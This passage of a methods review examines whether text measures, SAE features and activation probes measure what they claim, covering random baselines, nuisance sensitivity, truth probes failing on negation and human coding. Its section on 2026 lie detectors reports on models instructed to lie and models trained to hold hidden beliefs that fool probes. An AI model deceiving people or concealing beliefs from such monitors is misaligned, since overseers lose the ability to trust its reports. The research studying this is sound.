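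Heap and colleagues could tell the networks apart by measuring how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i in its strongest examples. A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature represents a concept, since features from the control with random inputs had it too. But some features in the trained models had both high entropy and a high label score, which suggests a concept that several words can express.

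Heap and colleagues cite a different result from 2023, when Bricken and colleagues found that label scores did separate trained single-layer networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues themselves also found lower scores for random copies of the smallest Pythia models. The baseline therefore varies with the network, and researchers need to measure it for the one they are studying. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score doesn't show that SAEs on trained models find anything of interest, but they don't conclude that these SAEs find nothing of interest.

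### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder, which holds the features' directions, at random values. In another, they let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. In a third, they fixed the encoder's directions, which largely determine what texts activate each feature, at random values and trained only the encoder's thresholds and the decoder.

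They reported that these SAEs came close to fully trained ones on three tests. Label scores were 0.87, against 0.90 for the trained SAEs. Accuracy at recognizing a concept from a single feature was 0.69 against 0.72, and scores for editing one fact without changing others were 0.73 against 0.72. No single random version matched the trained SAE on all three tests. The table shows results for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B.

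| Test | Fully trained | Decoder kept near random | Decoder fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Recognizing a concept | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Editing a fact | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The version that did best at editing facts was also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions used here typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681, which is still fairly close to the trained SAE's score.

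The version with a random encoder is the fairest comparison for label scores, because a label describes which texts activate a feature. Only about 30% of that version's features scored above 0.7. The versions with a random or nearly random decoder could still learn when to activate each feature, so their good label scores don't show that random features are easy to label.

Across several layers, models and designs, the trained SAEs were also better than the random versions by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 comparisons on recognizing concepts and 20 of 30 on editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. The random versions are most useful as a reference point. For example, a new design that scores 0.90 looks less impressive if an SAE with random parts scores 0.87.

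Untrained SAEs can also help identify a bad test. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Two of its tests switch off the features most tied to one concept and measure the effect on probes. With 500 features switched off, scores on both tests got worse as the SAEs trained, so the tests favored SAEs that had learned less. Chanin recommends against using either. The average label scores were fairly reliable, though, since a difference of 0.016 between two single runs was enough to rule out random variation on one SAE.

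### Reporting the score to beat

Researchers should report every score beside the best score obtainable without the label. Xupeng Chen proposes counting a score as evidence for a label only if the scorer beats every rule that ignores the label on the same test items, and shuffling the labels lowers its score to that of the best such rule or below. Researchers should choose the rules before they see the results, because the best of many rules tried afterwards may score well by luck. Even then, someone may later find a better rule that ignores the label.

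Lexicons and probes need the same comparison, but with something else left out.

| Result to support | What to leave out | Possible baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion improves a lexicon | The added words | Count only the seeds |
| A probe detects regret | The text of the answer | Use only its place in the exchange |
| Activations add to the words | The activations | Train a classifier on word counts |
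| A label describes a feature | The label | Use only the position and number of marks |
| A feature reflects learning | The network's training | Label features from a random network |

Hazenoot and colleagues reported such a baseline for corporate governance, and their best probe barely beat a classifier based on words and word pairs.

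## Separating the concept from what accompanies it

A regret probe can beat every baseline that ignores the text and still respond partly to sadness, because those baselines don't control for sadness in the text. Researchers therefore need to check that the probe's score agrees with other measures of regret and doesn't simply follow measures of something else. In the 1950s, psychologists worked out how to test both.

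### Several traits, several methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that a new measure should agree with very different measures of the same trait (convergent evidence) but not too closely with measures of other traits (discriminant evidence). A social intelligence test failed the discriminant requirement in a 1936 study by R. L. Thorndike. Three of its subtests correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, but with subtests of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48, so there was little reason to think the test measured a separate ability.

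To collect both kinds of evidence, researchers measure several traits with several methods and put all the correlations in one table. The example below covers attitudes toward fathers, bosses and peers, each measured by an interview and by a checklist of descriptive traits. Correlations between the two measures of the same attitude are in bold.

| | Interview: father | Interview: boss | Interview: peer | Checklist: father | Checklist: boss |
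|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview: boss | 0.64 | | | | |
| Interview: peer | 0.65 | 0.76 | | | |
| Checklist: father | **0.40** | 0.08 | 0.09 | | |
| Checklist: boss | 0.19 | **−0.10** | −0.03 | 0.23 | |
| Checklist: peer | 0.27 | 0.11 | **0.23** | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Campbell and Fiske require the bold values to be clearly above zero, which rules out the measures of attitude toward bosses. Each bold value should also exceed the correlations between different attitudes measured by different methods. Attitude toward fathers passes, while attitude toward peers narrowly fails (0.23 against 0.27). More strictly, each bold value should exceed the correlations between different attitudes measured by the same method. No attitude meets this requirement, because the interview scores for different attitudes correlate at 0.64 to 0.76. Finally, the attitudes should relate to each other in the same way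 under every method.

Much of the 0.64 correlation between interview scores for fathers and bosses seems to come from the interview itself. Interview scores for fathers and peers correlate just as strongly, and the correlation between fathers and bosses nearly disappears when the two attitudes are measured by different methods. Without these comparisons, a researcher might conclude from the 0.64 that people have a general attitude toward authority.

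Probes for regret and sadness built from one template could correlate at 0.8, while the regret probe and a regret lexicon correlate at only 0.3. In that case, the higher correlation may come mostly from the shared template. Campbell and Fiske treat independence between methods as a matter of degree. Agreement between similar methods is evidence of reliability, and it becomes evidence of validity as the methods become more different.

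### Perfect accuracy with the wrong score

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) demonstrates with a simple example that accuracy can't replace discriminant evidence. Let T be 1 if a post expresses regret and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 if the post is sad and 0 otherwise. One score equals T, and the other equals T + 0.5N. A threshold of 0.75 identifies regret perfectly with either score, but the second score also rises when a post is sad.

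| Post | T | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|
| Regretful and sad | 1 | 1.5 |
| Regretful but not sad | 1 | 1 |
| Sad but not regretful | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every regretful post above every other post, so both have an AUC of 1. Any weight on N between 0 and 1 gives the same AUC. But if someone rewrites a regretful post to remove only the sadness, the first score stays at 1 and the second falls from 1.5 to 1.

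The difference matters when a researcher compares averages. Suppose 20% of posts express regret in each of two forums, but 80% of posts are sad in one forum and 20% in the other. The first score averages 0.2 in both forums. The second averages 0.6 in the sadder forum and 0.3 in the other, so the sadder forum appears twice as regretful.

### Editing only the nuisance

Klein measured how much this happens by editing texts so that only the nuisance changed. The experiment covered four pairs of target and nuisance and two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each pair and model, Klein built 70 probes from seven layers, using difference of means, logistic regression and a third linear method, and repeated this on three training samples. In the main condition, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training texts. For example, 90% of surgeons' biographies were about men and 90%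 of nurses' biographies were about women.

Crowd workers had already rewritten the restaurant reviews to change the opinion of the food but not of the service. For the other texts, a language model made the edits. It swapped names, pronouns and other gendered words in biographies, and replaced phrases in Amazon reviews, such as "doesn't work" with "fails" to remove a negation. Sensitivity to the nuisance is

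CF = (average change in score when only N changes) / (average difference in score between the two values of T)

A value of 0 means that changing the nuisance causes no net change in the score, and 1 means that it moves the score as far as changing the target would. The table gives the range among probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
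|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative review | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

The best AUC was at least 0.966 in every case. For some of the restaurant probes, rewriting a review's comments about the food moved the "service" score most of the way from one class to the other. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, moved scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06.

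Higher accuracy didn't reliably go with lower sensitivity to the accompanying concept. Among the more accurate probes, the rank correlation between accuracy and this sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the setting. Checking that a probe's score responds to the target concept didn't identify the less sensitive probes either. Every restaurant probe within 0.01 of the best AUC responded strongly (0.84 to 1.19) when the opinion of the service changed, regardless of its sensitivity to food.

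The training data mattered more than how strongly the nuisance is associated with the target in ordinary text. Negative Amazon reviews contain a negation about twice as often as positive ones (64% versus 30%), but first-person words are about equally common in both. Yet when Klein made each nuisance match the target in 90% of training texts, the probes became more sensitive to the first person (medians of 0.12 to 0.17) than to negation (0.05 to 0.06). The way someone collects examples can therefore make a probe sensitive to an attribute that is harmless in ordinary text.

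When target and nuisance were unrelated in the training data, the most accurate probes had a sensitivity within 0.08 of zero on the biographies and Amazon reviews. On restaurant reviews, the sensitivity of Qwen probes still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28. Individual scores also moved by a median of 0.25, with increases and decreases partly canceling out. One reason is that service and food have similar directions in the models' activations (cosines of 0.65 to 0.83), so balanced examples don't fully separate them.

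These results depend on the edits leaving the target unchanged, which is hard to guarantee. Klein used only edits that two language models both approved. The approval rate ranged from 41% for restaurant edits to 93% for biography edits. According to human labels, 94% of the approved restaurant pairs were correct, but the filter also rejected half of the correct pairs. Two other language models each judged between 12% and 22% of the approved negation edits to be faulty, for instance because the edit had weakened the opinion. However, the ranking of probes by sensitivity barely depended on the filter.

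### Choosing a probe with conflicting cases

Researchers can choose probes that are less sensitive to a nuisance without edited texts if they have labels for it. Klein compared the probe with the highest AUC on development data, which is the usual choice, with the probe that did best on cases where the target and nuisance conflict, such as biographies of female surgeons and male nurses. Klein then repeated the selection with extra probes, trained on activations after removing the direction that separates the two nuisance values within each class. The table gives sensitivity for Qwen and then Gemma.

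| Setting | Highest AUC | Best on conflicting cases | Same, with extra probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| Occupation / gender | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Review / negation | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Review / first person | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |

Selection on conflicting cases lowered AUC by at most 0.012 on average, and by at most 0.007 with the extra probes. AUC can fall much more when the nuisance is a useful clue. In a supplementary test on toxic comments, where the nuisance was a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people, selection cut the sensitivity of one type of Qwen probe from 0.67 to 0.09 but lowered its AUC by 0.156. Some loss is expected here, because the probe relies less on a clue that predicts the labels in the original data.

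A score can perform well on conflicting cases and still be invalid. If every surgeon in the test is a woman and every nurse is a man, a score that detects only gender can separate the two occupations perfectly. Klein's method also covers only the nuisances a researcher thinks to name. The experiment did not test SAE features or larger models.

### Distances renamed as social concepts

The problem is worse when researchers have no labels for either the target or the nuisance. Li and colleagues, who criticized "measurement by renaming", argue that an embedding alone can't determine which of its dimensions is the construct. They model each text as D = G(c, z), where c is the construct and z holds nuisances such as topic, length and author. All these factors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. With h = (c, z) and any rotation R, define

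h′ = Rh and G′(x) = G(Rᵀx)

Then G′(h′) = G(RᵀRh) = G(h), so the rotated factors generate the same texts. Rotation also leaves the distribution of the factors unchanged. With one nuisance z, for example, (c + z)/√2 and (c − z)/√2 are again two independent standard normal variables. Fitting only the distribution of texts therefore cannot determine whether a learned factor is c or (c + z)/√2.

The proof relies on the normal distribution, which rotation doesn't change, and on the absence of labels, edited texts or other information about c. It shows that the data can't single out the construct, but it doesn't show that every embedding mixes the construct with nuisances. An SAE adds the assumption that few features are active at once. This breaks the symmetry because rotating a vector with few nonzero entries usually produces one with many. But sparsity can itself favor a mixture, as feature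 absorption shows.

Even an embedding that separates c from z perfectly can produce a bad measure. If researchers measure a paper's novelty by its distance from earlier work, they get

‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖² = ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖² + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

If a novelty score adds the squared distances in ideas and topic, a paper with 1 for ideas and 9 for topic gets a score of 10, while a paper with 4 for ideas and 1 for topic gets 5. The paper with less original ideas therefore appears twice as novel.

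Li and colleagues propose a Construct Validity Protocol with three phases. Researchers first define the construct, list the main nuisances and collect texts that experts consider high, low or borderline. They then design the measure to reduce the nuisances, for example by masking names, or by rewriting each text to remove the construct and subtracting the rewritten version's score. Finally, they fill in a "validity card" with evidence of stability under small changes, evidence of agreement with an independent measure, and discriminant evidence. Where possible, they also report whether the measure differs between known groups and predicts outside outcomes.

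Two regressions test discriminant validity. The first measures how well the nuisance variables predict the score, and the second tests whether the score helps predict human labels once those variables are in the model. Li and colleagues ran both on a gratitude score, using a dataset of short comments with human emotion labels. Length and style explained 2% of the variation in the score, and topic variables explained 78%. Adding the score to a model containing the nuisance variables raised the AUC for human labels from 0.966 to 0.983.

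The 78% is less alarming than it looks, because the topic variables came from word counts and probably included the main way people express gratitude. The top-scoring comments were "Thanks!!", "Thank you!" and "Thanks". The regression also doesn't hold the construct fixed. If regret and sadness correlate at 0.5, sadness will explain 25% of the variation even in a perfect regret score. Klein's edits avoid both problems where editing is possible.

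Li and colleagues also coded 17 influential papers that proposed measures of social concepts between 2020 and 2025. Eleven reported solid evidence of reliability, mostly agreement between annotators. Only one provided solid evidence of convergent validity. None fully demonstrated discriminant validity, though 11 had partial evidence of it. No second team of raters coded the papers, but the gap between the evidence for reliability and the evidence for validity is large.

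### Whether features isolate known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs and probes on concepts they could control. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They varied how often two values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, occurred together. For each concept, they found the SAE feature or probe in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B whose output correlated most strongly with the labels.

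Probes did better than SAEs until the correlation between the two concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. The probes' scores held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. Among the SAEs, a design trained on the differences between pairs of sentences usually scored at or near the top, and its scores stayed stable even when the two concepts always occurred together.

To see whether each feature stood for one concept, Mueller and colleagues computed

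D = 1 + Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is concept j's share of the feature's predictive importance, and the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. D is 1 if the feature predicts a single concept and 0 if it predicts all equally well. SAE features had high values, but a similar formula for concepts gave low ones, because each concept was spread over many features. Classifiers generally needed about ten features to reach their best performance. A researcher who picks the top feature for a concept may therefore get a fairly specific measure that covers only part of it.

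Klein's results give reason to be more cautious than Mueller and colleagues, who suggest that with the right design, a correlated attribute may not be a concern unless the correlation is nearly complete. A nuisance that matches the target in 70% of balanced training texts has a correlation of only 0.4 with it, yet at that level Klein's most accurate Qwen probes for service had a sensitivity to food of 0.15 to 0.54. The two studies also measure different things, and a high correlation with the right labels can hide a substantial response to something else. For example, if the target T and the nuisance N are uncorrelated and have equal variance in the test data, a score of T + 0.5N still correlates with T at 1/√1.25 = 0.89.

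Strengthening a concept's top feature also changed several unrelated concepts in the model's final layer, so a feature that detects one concept may also affect others.

### What the word "not" revealed

Testing on new data can reveal a nuisance variable that nobody identified in advance, if the variable's relation to the target concept changes in that data. In an early example, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a published truth probe that used a small neural network. They trained it on statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, using LLaMA 30B. The probe was 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer, on scientific facts, a topic left out of training. It was only 37% to 41% accurate on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing.

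Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that accompanies truth in simple statements.

One property that can accompany truth is the probability of the text. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the truth of statements like "The city of Paris is in France" correlated at 0.85 with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned them. For negated statements, the correlation was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, which makes the sentence false. Negating statements about the meanings of Spanish words changed the correlation from 0.95 to −0.89.

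If N in the formula T + αN is 1 for probable text and 0 otherwise, then N equals T in simple statements, so true ones score 1 + α and false ones score 0. In negated statements the relation reverses, so true ones score 1 and false ones score α. The ranking flips, giving a result below chance, only if α is greater than 1, meaning that the nuisance outweighs truth. A probe with α = 0.5 would pass this test if its scores contained no noise. Reversing a correlation therefore detects strong dependence on a nuisance, while edits like Klein's can also measure weaker dependence.

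Training on statements together with their negations breaks the link between truth and probability, and Marks and Tegmark found that it helped probes work on other datasets. The language model also matters. In LLaMA-2-13B, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, but in the 70B model they separated along the same direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe, though it used a lenient criterion that counted any AUC above 0.5 as success.

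With the same training data, a probe's usefulness can depend on the layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple statements about cities in Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, their AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered only in the middle layers. In layer 7, a direction that reverses with negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with 10% for a direction that doesn't reverse. In later layers, the direction that doesn't reverse dominated. Choosing the earliest layer with near-perfect accuracy would therefore have meant choosing one of the worst layers for negation.

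Probes that handle negation can still fail elsewhere. One probe, trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country, had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was present in a different direction.

### Lie detectors in 2026

Confounding factors are more complicated for current truth probes because assistants follow instructions and play roles. Training a model to be an assistant can also change which properties occur together. Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred much better between factual statements and sycophantic lies in base models than in the chat models made from them.

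In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. In the first test, true answers came with the assistant's instructions and false ones with the character's, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the instructions. In the second, both true and false answers came with the character's instructions.

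Three further tests each reversed a correlation. In one, examples in the prompt made false answers more probable than true ones. In another, the model played someone who privately held a false belief. In the third, only the wrong answer obeyed a formatting rule. For example, when the model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, its correct answer was "(13)" and its wrong answer was "[11]". The table gives the AUC on Llama 3.3 70B for three earlier probes and a new one.

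| Training examples | Separate instructions | Same instructions | Probability | Private belief | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, some negated | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Statements plus questions with orders to answer wrongly (new) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

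All but one of the earlier probes ranked obedient wrong answers above disobedient right ones, and the exception gave reversed results on other tests. The probes had apparently learned to treat obedience as a sign of honesty, because an assistant's honest answers usually follow instructions. The new probe's training data included cases where obeying meant giving a false answer, so its perfect results on the last three tests are unsurprising. Its score of 0.98 on characters that were not in its training data is stronger evidence.

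A low score on the character tests isn't always a defect, because the probe may be tracking whether an answer fits the character's beliefs, a different construct that other researchers might want to measure. But someone using that probe to warn users about false claims would miss many of them.

A probe can also pass all the named tests and still fail under other conditions. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" had a nearly perfect AUC in all three reversed tests, but an AUC of only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are other nuisances not yet found, and that their own probe may depend on some of them.

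Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors, including two activation probes, on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. On ordinary models told to lie, all four detectors worked better with more capable models. On the specially trained models, both probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. Only a language model that read the written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Part of that advantage came from the test's design, because Cooney had used the written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

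## Checking a measure against human readers

Anyone can look up whether Paris is in France, but someone has to read a post to judge whether it expresses regret, and two readers may disagree. Scholars who measure concepts in text have a routine for turning these judgments into data good enough to test a measure.

### Codebooks and coders

Researchers first define the construct, then expand the definition into a codebook, a set of written rules with examples and decisions about borderline cases. A codebook for regret would have to settle whether "I should have bought Bitcoin in 2010" counts when the writer is joking. Several people practice on a few texts, discuss their disagreements and revise the rules. They then code new texts without seeing the measure's scores or each other's answers. If they agree well enough, the researchers compare their codes with the scores.

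Liang, Ng and Tsang (2023), in *Word embedding enrichment for dictionary construction*, followed this routine to test a lexicon of political incivility in Cantonese. They took their definition from earlier research, which describes incivility as an unnecessarily disrespectful tone toward the participants in a discussion or its topics. Their coding rule narrowed this to vulgarity and name-calling, and it counted insults to a person but not to a company. Two native speakers coded 200 comments, settled their disagreements and then coded another 100 to test their reliability, agreeing on 94% of them.

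Coders who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each coder had assigned codes at random but used each category as often as they actually did. Liang and colleagues' coders had a kappa of 0.88, which implies that chance would have produced about 50% agreement. The correction matters more for rare concepts. If two coders each mark 5% of posts as regretful at random, they will agree on 90.5% of posts, nearly always because neither marked regret. Observed agreement of 94% would then give a kappa of only 0.37.

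A low kappa can mean that the rules are vague, that the coders need more training or that the texts don't contain enough information. *ValiTex* (Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner, 2023) suggests that researchers try coding some texts by hand before they build a measure. It argues that if people can't recognize the construct, software will probably fail too, perhaps by measuring something that merely occurs alongside the construct.

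### Three kinds of evidence

Birkenmaier and colleagues reviewed how researchers validate text measures and found that only 9% of the validation steps came with a statement of what kind of evidence they provided. Under their framework, since renamed ValiText, researchers should provide three kinds of evidence. *ValiText* (Birkenmaier, 2024) illustrates them with a study by Samory and colleagues on detecting sexism in social media posts.

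Substantive evidence is reason to expect that the construct appears in the texts in a form the method can measure. Samory and colleagues reviewed definitions of sexism and survey scales from social psychology, then wrote a codebook around four components, including "behavioral expectations" and "endorsement of inequality". They tried out the codebook by sorting the scales' questions into the components.

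Structural evidence concerns how the measure works. Samory and colleagues listed the words that most influenced their classifiers and looked for patterns in the posts that the best classifier got wrong. They also made small edits that turned sexist sentences into harmless ones. Some classifiers trained on the edited sentences relied on more general words.

External evidence comes from comparing a measure's scores with independent information, such as human codes or behavior outside the text. Samory and colleagues compared their classifiers' output with the codes people had given to posts, and reported F1 scores.

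Birkenmaier and colleagues warn that external evidence isn't enough on its own, because a badly biased measure can still correlate with the right outcome. For example, a regret score that mostly counts first-person words might match human codes well on a forum where regretful posts are personal and the other posts are about news. Listing the words that most influence the score would reveal the problem.

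Substantive evidence is harder to provide for SAE features because no theory led researchers to expect them. Once they have a label, researchers can still write a definition and a codebook, provided they do so before looking at the texts they will use to test the label.

The checklist relies on researchers to assess their own work, and Birkenmaier acknowledges that they may interpret the steps in their own favor. Low (2026) describes a similar gap in psychology, where researchers hold questionnaires to standards of validity and reliability that they generally don't apply to language models that score texts.

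### Sentiment tools against human coders

Researchers have compared sentiment measures with human coding more often than measures of any other construct, and ready-made word lists have done poorly. *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (2021) tested many methods on Dutch headlines about the economy. Trained coders and crowd workers did best, followed by machine learning, especially deep learning. None of the dictionaries came close to an acceptable level. *What's the Tone?* (Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues, 2019) compared five ready-made sentiment tools on economic news and found little overlap between them, so two researchers could draw different conclusions from the same articles if they used different tools.

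Lexicons made for a particular kind of text can agree better with human readers. In *The Automatic Analysis of Emotion in Political Speech Based on Transcripts*, Cochrane, Rheault and colleagues (2021) built a lexicon from seven pairs of seed words, such as "good" and "bad", using embeddings trained on Canadian parliamentary debates. They tested it on about 1,000 sentences from the debates that three people had rated from negative to positive. The lexicon put 74% of the sentences on the correct side of the midpoint and explained 41% of the variation in the ratings, more than any of five established dictionaries. The comparison favored the dictionaries because it left out sentences they couldn't score, which for Lexicoder were 29% of the sentences.

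The choice of seeds still mattered. "Good" and "bad" alone did nearly as well as all seven pairs, while "correct" and "wrong" contributed little. As a control, the researchers tried "here" and "there", which predicted sentiment very poorly.

Cochrane and colleagues also asked whether the transcripts contained the emotion. Three other people watched video clips of the same sentences, and both they and the transcript readers rated sentiment and arousal, meaning how animated or subdued the speaker was. Readers and viewers tended to agree on sentiment, but no reader-viewer pair agreed on arousal. For one pair, the intraclass correlation was 0.42 for sentiment and 0.06 for arousal.

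Yet the readers mostly agreed with one another about arousal, and their ratings were consistent when they repeated the task three months later. Someone with only the transcripts would have concluded that arousal was measurable and could have trained a probe to reproduce the readers' ratings. The probe might have been accurate, but it would have measured how animated the words seem on the page.

### Agreement with a codebook and agreement with the public

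Liang and colleagues built an incivility lexicon of 1,956 words by expanding a list of 307 seeds in up to 15 rounds and checking every new word by hand. They counted a comment as uncivil if it contained any word in the lexicon. On comments labeled by human coders, the lexicon was 92% accurate, while the best machine learning model in the comparison reached 79%.

This result may not contradict the ones on Dutch headlines, because the constructs differ. Under the coding rule, a comment was uncivil if it contained vulgarity or name-calling, and the lexicon lists vulgar words and insulting names. Few constructs are so closely tied to particular words. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human coders classed as hate speech only 5% of tweets containing words from a hate speech lexicon. They used their own lexicon to choose which comments to code, so the 92% may not apply to the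 forums as a whole.

Liang and colleagues then asked 822 Hong Kong residents to rate comments on four seven-point scales, such as polite to impolite. Each person rated ten comments from a pool of 500, so each comment got about 16 ratings. Comments with words from the lexicon averaged 4.08 for incivility, and the others 3.52. The researchers also classed a comment as uncivil if more than half of its raters scored it above the midpoint. The lexicon's labels matched these classifications for only 57.2% of comments.

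In the published counts, a majority of raters judged 150 of the 341 comments with listed words uncivil (44%), compared with 23 of the 159 without them (14%). The lexicon therefore picks up something people react to, but its agreement with the majority judgment is low, with a kappa of about 0.23. The trained coders' codes predicted the public's view only slightly better than machine learning did, with an accuracy of around 60%. Liang and colleagues suggest that people may expect swearing on these forums and not take offense.

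The lexicon is a good measure of vulgarity and name-calling but a poor measure of what people in Hong Kong find uncivil. Agreement with the coders can't show which of the two it measures, because the coders were following a rule that defined vulgarity and name-calling. A researcher could use the lexicon to study how often users swear, but would need ratings from a forum's readers to find out whether it feels hostile.

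People can also agree with a measure because they make the same mistake. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) discusses a study in which ChatGPT and human raters judged from transcripts whether people on speed dates were attracted to each other. ChatGPT's judgments correlated with the raters' at 0.21 to 0.35, but the correlation with whether the couple exchanged contact details was only about 0.12. Both ChatGPT and the raters treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction.

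Pita argues that agreement with coders is evidence of reliability, and proposes splitting a construct into parts that can be checked separately. For regret, the parts might be that the writer did or failed to do something, that the writer now wishes it had gone differently, and that the text isn't just a polite formula. A coder or a language model would quote the words that support each part, and a written rule would combine the answers. "We regret any inconvenience" would fail on the second and third parts. If a code is wrong, researchers can see which part caused the error. Readers can check the quotations, though they don't prove that a language model used them to reach its answer.

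### Naming a topic after finding it

Topic models are the closest precedent for feature labels. The best-known human test of topics is word intrusion, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009. Annotators try to pick out an intruder from a topic's most probable words. The intruder is a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "painting, paintings, casualties, painter, literary, poems". The intruder, "casualties", is easy to spot if the other words belong together. Random guessing would succeed one time in six.

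Chang and colleagues used the test to show that a model's ability to predict unseen text was a poor guide to whether people could interpret its topics. Human tests are slow and expensive, however, so developers looked for an automatic score that agreed with people. They settled on normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI, which divides the PMI of two words by its highest possible value:

NPMI(w₁, w₂) = PMI(w₁, w₂) / (−log₂ p(w₁ and w₂))

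NPMI is 1 for words that only occur together and 0 for unrelated words. In the invented corpus of a million posts, "regret" and "mistake" had a PMI of 3 and shared 80 posts, so their NPMI is 3/13.6, or 0.22. A topic's score is the average NPMI over all pairs of its top words. This score correlated with human judgments for the topic models of the time, and developers began to use it instead of human tests.

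Hoyle and colleagues examined 40 later papers that introduced topic models based on neural networks. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, and none reported a systematic human evaluation. Only 28% explicitly named the collection of texts used to compute the coherence score, even though that collection affects how well the score agrees with human judgments.

In one comparison on Wikipedia articles, a classical model's topics scored 0.156 on average and a neural model's scored 0.256. The newer topics also looked different, and one of the neural model's best was "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae". Nobody had checked whether people found such topics easier to interpret. Many neural models build on word embeddings, which are mathematically close to PMI, so they may produce high-scoring topics that are no clearer to readers.

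Hoyle and colleagues had crowd workers evaluate one classical and two neural models using word intrusion and direct ratings. The automatic score showed a clear winner where the human judgments did not. So although it had matched people's judgments of older models, the score was no longer a safe basis for comparing new ones.

Feature labels could have the same problem. Paulo and colleagues compared fuzzing scores with human ratings for 81 labels of features from particular SAEs, and found that the two correlate. Developers who use such scores to choose between new SAE designs assume that the correlation holds for those designs too, which only new human ratings can test.

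Word intrusion also leaves much of a topic's name untested. The topic of "wish", "mistake" and "back" that a scholar called regret could easily pass even if most of its documents were about returning goods ordered by mistake, so checking the name requires reading the documents. Word intrusion doesn't show whether two topics are the same, either. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) proposes a separate human task for that, Topic Word Mixing, because researchers had previously measured the distinctness of topics only automatically. Catalogs of features with nearly interchangeable labels need a similar check.

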